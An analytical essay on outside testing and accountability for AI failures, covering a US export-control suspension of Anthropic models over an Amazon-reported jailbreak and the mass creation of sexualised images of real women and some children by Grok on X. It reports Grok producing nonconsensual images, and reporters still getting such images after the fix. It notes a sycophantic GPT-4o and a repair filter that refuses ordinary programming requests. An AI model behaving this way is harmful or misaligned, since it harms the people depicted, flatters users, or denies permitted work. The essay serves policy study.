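Suppose that suspending a model does 1 unit of harm a day to the company and its customers, and that a serious jailbreak would do 20 units a day to the public. If there is a 10% chance that the jailbreak is serious, leaving the model online during two days of testing has an expected harm of 0.10 × 20 × 2 = 4 units, while suspending it does 2. Officials could therefore reasonably suspend the model before testing even if they thought the jailbreak was probably minor. The figure of 20 would be far too high, however, if only a few trusted researchers knew the technique. Once tests show that the jailbreak is minor, each further day of suspension does 1 unit of harm and prevents none, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

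The administration may have had other reasons for the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion did contribute to the order, fixing the jailbreak couldn't have resolved it. Sacks denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's earlier disputes, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

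### The repair and the return

Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without an agreement. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, the letter also covered those organisations' foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day.

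The repair was a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and The Decoder notes that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so if those tests were right, the repair mainly changed which Claude model handled these requests.

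CAISI examined the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This verdict rests on Anthropic's word. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World, Lutnick said only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. If CAISI did find the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its work casts doubt on the reason for suspending the model, so its results would be particularly useful to the public.

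Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and cited CAISI. It's unclear from his answer whether CAISI had tested the jailbreak before the letter went out, only a day after Jassy's call. Kessler also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

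Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary arrangement for developers to give officials access up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it, and after what happened in June, developers may not feel free to decline.

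### Whether export law covers a chatbot

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 plausibly authorises it. Under export control rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

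Chips cross borders, but a chatbot's users receive only text. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been controlling:

- *The model's weights.* These are the clearest example of a technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them wouldn't affect ordinary users. It would affect some of Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people needed for the repair.
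- *Dangerous answers.* Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on showing that the filters don't work, which was the disputed point.
- *Any use of the model.* Export law hasn't traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

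An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter named the two models but didn't specify any controlled answers. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". He also thought it might conflict with free speech protections, because courts have treated published code as protected expression. When the controls ended, so did the most urgent reason for a court to decide the matter.

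The letter's secrecy also left other developers unable to tell what kind of jailbreak would lead to the same treatment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Several people who accept that a government may need to stop a release, including Rozenshtein and Senator Mark Warner, want Congress to write proper rules, as does Anthropic. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block a model that outside assessment showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism.

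### Grok's sexualised images

Finding the flaw in Grok took no expertise. In late December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women with public requests that Grok show the women in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same conversations, and some of them showed children. Most of the targets had posted a photograph but had never asked Grok for anything.

Because the pictures were public, outsiders could count them. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, collected about 20,000 images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which X had sued, took a random sample of the same size from a much larger set. The *New York Times* made its own estimate.

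| | Period | Images | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 collected | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% of all the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| *New York Times* | Nine days to 8 January | 4.4 million posted | At least 1.8 million (41%) were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 sampled from 4.6 million | About 3 million (65%) were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children |

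The estimates differ mostly because they answer different questions. Chance explains very little of the gap, since a random sample of 20,000 images gives CCDH's 65% a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on about 100 images in the sample. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even before allowing for mistakes in judging age from a picture. CCDH also didn't examine the original photographs or the requests, so its total includes an unknown number of pictures that people had requested of themselves or that were already sexualised before Grok changed them. Even with a large allowance for these pictures, the problem was enormous.

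On 9 January, X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on its platform to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. California then sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after X gave them assurances.

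The sequence suggests that official pressure mattered, but X also faced a public outcry, and it changed the feature before any investigation had finished. The change was incomplete. Reuters reporters later asked the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the person in the picture hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. By then Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such images, so anyone who checked only that account would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

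### Who answers for what

Developers, official bodies and volunteers can all get things wrong, and people need a way to hold them to account. Five questions help show how well people can do this.

| | Developer | Official body | Volunteer or campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the mandate? | Its owners | A legislature, by statute | Nobody, or a charity's board and donors |
| What standard applies? | The law and its own policies | The statute and any published rules | Whatever the tester chooses |
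| Who can check the evidence? | Mostly its own staff | Courts and legislators, if they can obtain it | Anyone, if the tester publishes it |
| Who can appeal? | Users, usually to the company itself | The company it acts against | The company, by replying in public or suing |
| Who pays for an error? | Users and bystanders | The company and its customers | People or firms that the tester wrongly accuses |

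Nobody needs a mandate to publish a finding, so volunteers' lack of one matters less than it may seem. The Commerce Department did need one, because it could threaten Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties. Congress had given it power over exports, and the legal dispute is about whether that power extended to a chatbot. Amazon falls between the two, because it had no official role but its report had more effect than most volunteers' findings ever will.

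The standards in the two cases were very different. Ofcom was applying the Online Safety Act, which required X to assess the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service and to remove such content quickly. X could read those duties before it launched the feature, but Anthropic had no equivalent rules to consult. According to press reports cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, a test that no current model would pass. Although developers wrote them, the severity scales that Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum later drafted might make such a demand harder to defend.

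Campaign groups provided the evidence that was easiest to check. CCDH explained how it had sampled the images, and a sceptic with access to X's public posts could repeat most of the work, but not the part involving images of children, which are illegal to hold. Three separate counts also gave readers some protection against one group's mistakes. In the Anthropic case, the government didn't publish its letter, Amazon didn't publish its report, and CAISI didn't publish its test results. The summaries available to the public came from people who had a stake in the outcome.

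The options for appeal depended heavily on who was affected. Ofcom has to give a company its provisional findings and consider the reply before it decides, and the company can then appeal to a tribunal. Anthropic's practical remedy was to send senior staff to Washington. This took more than two weeks, even for a company investors valued at $965 billion, and a small developer might not have got the meeting. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had no part in the process. The women in Grok's pictures could complain to X, go to the police or sue, but none of these would have removed a picture before strangers saw it.

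Most of the people harmed by the errors hadn't made them. Women lost their privacy because X decided to launch the feature. If the government misjudged Amazon's report, its mistake harmed Anthropic and its customers through the suspension, and it still harms programmers through a filter that rejects more of their ordinary work. Moussouris argues that such filters leave defenders with more undiscovered bugs while attackers continue using other tools. A pseudonymous tester who makes a false claim risks only the pseudonym's reputation, although that matters to someone who hopes to be hired under it.

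### Participation, unpaid work and legal power

Supporters of public testing often defend it as a form of democratic participation. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which Data & Society published with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, takes this idea seriously but criticises many of the events held in its name. The philosopher John Dewey's definition of a public is useful for deciding who ought to participate. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defined a public as everyone affected indirectly by other people's dealings, and affected so much that someone needs to look after the consequences. The women in Grok's pictures fit this definition. They took no part in the exchange between Grok and the person who typed the request, so a test that consulted only Grok's users would have missed them.

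Testers who report a failure need to be right about it, but they don't need to be representative of the public. Nobody elected them, and those who publicise a failure tend to have time, confidence and followers. CCDH also has its own political aims, but millions of images were on X whatever its motives were. Representation matters more when testers define the harm, for instance by deciding whether an ordinary beach photograph counts as sexualised. An official body should make its own decision on that before it punishes anyone.

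Another criticism, which the Grok case supports, is that public testing shifts official duties onto unpaid people. X had every request and picture on its own servers, so it could have counted them far more easily than anyone else. Instead, women had to search for altered pictures of themselves and report them one by one, while charities used donations to estimate the total. In December 2025 the European Commission had fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to its public data, which made outside counting harder.

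The best reply is that some of this work loses its value if the responsible body takes it over. If X had done the count itself, someone else would have had to check it, and Ofcom can't watch every conversation for the first sign of trouble. Stopping volunteers from testing wouldn't make officials do more of it. The burden would be fairer if regulators required companies to count known harms and open their data, and paid outsiders for work that regulators had come to rely on. Volunteers could then stop counting once they had shown that a harm was occurring.

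Others think that only a body with legal powers can make a company repair its product. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak privately, but Anthropic introduced the new filter only after the government's order. X went beyond its paywall only after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't provide such powers, because nobody can use it to take a company to court for ignoring an outside finding.

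But legal power is not always necessary. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days without being ordered to. Legal power can also be too narrow. Ofcom announced in February that it couldn't investigate how the standalone Grok service, one source of the illegal images, created them, because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. An agency can also force a company to make the wrong fix. The Commerce Department got its filter, but the filter may have done little for security if Opus 4.8 can do the same work.

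An agency is less likely to make that mistake if it has to show its evidence. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to publish their reasons within a few days, leaving out only the method of attack. They would have to lift the suspension unless independent tests supported it. The law could also set developers a deadline for answering outside reports, including those from people without access to senior officials.
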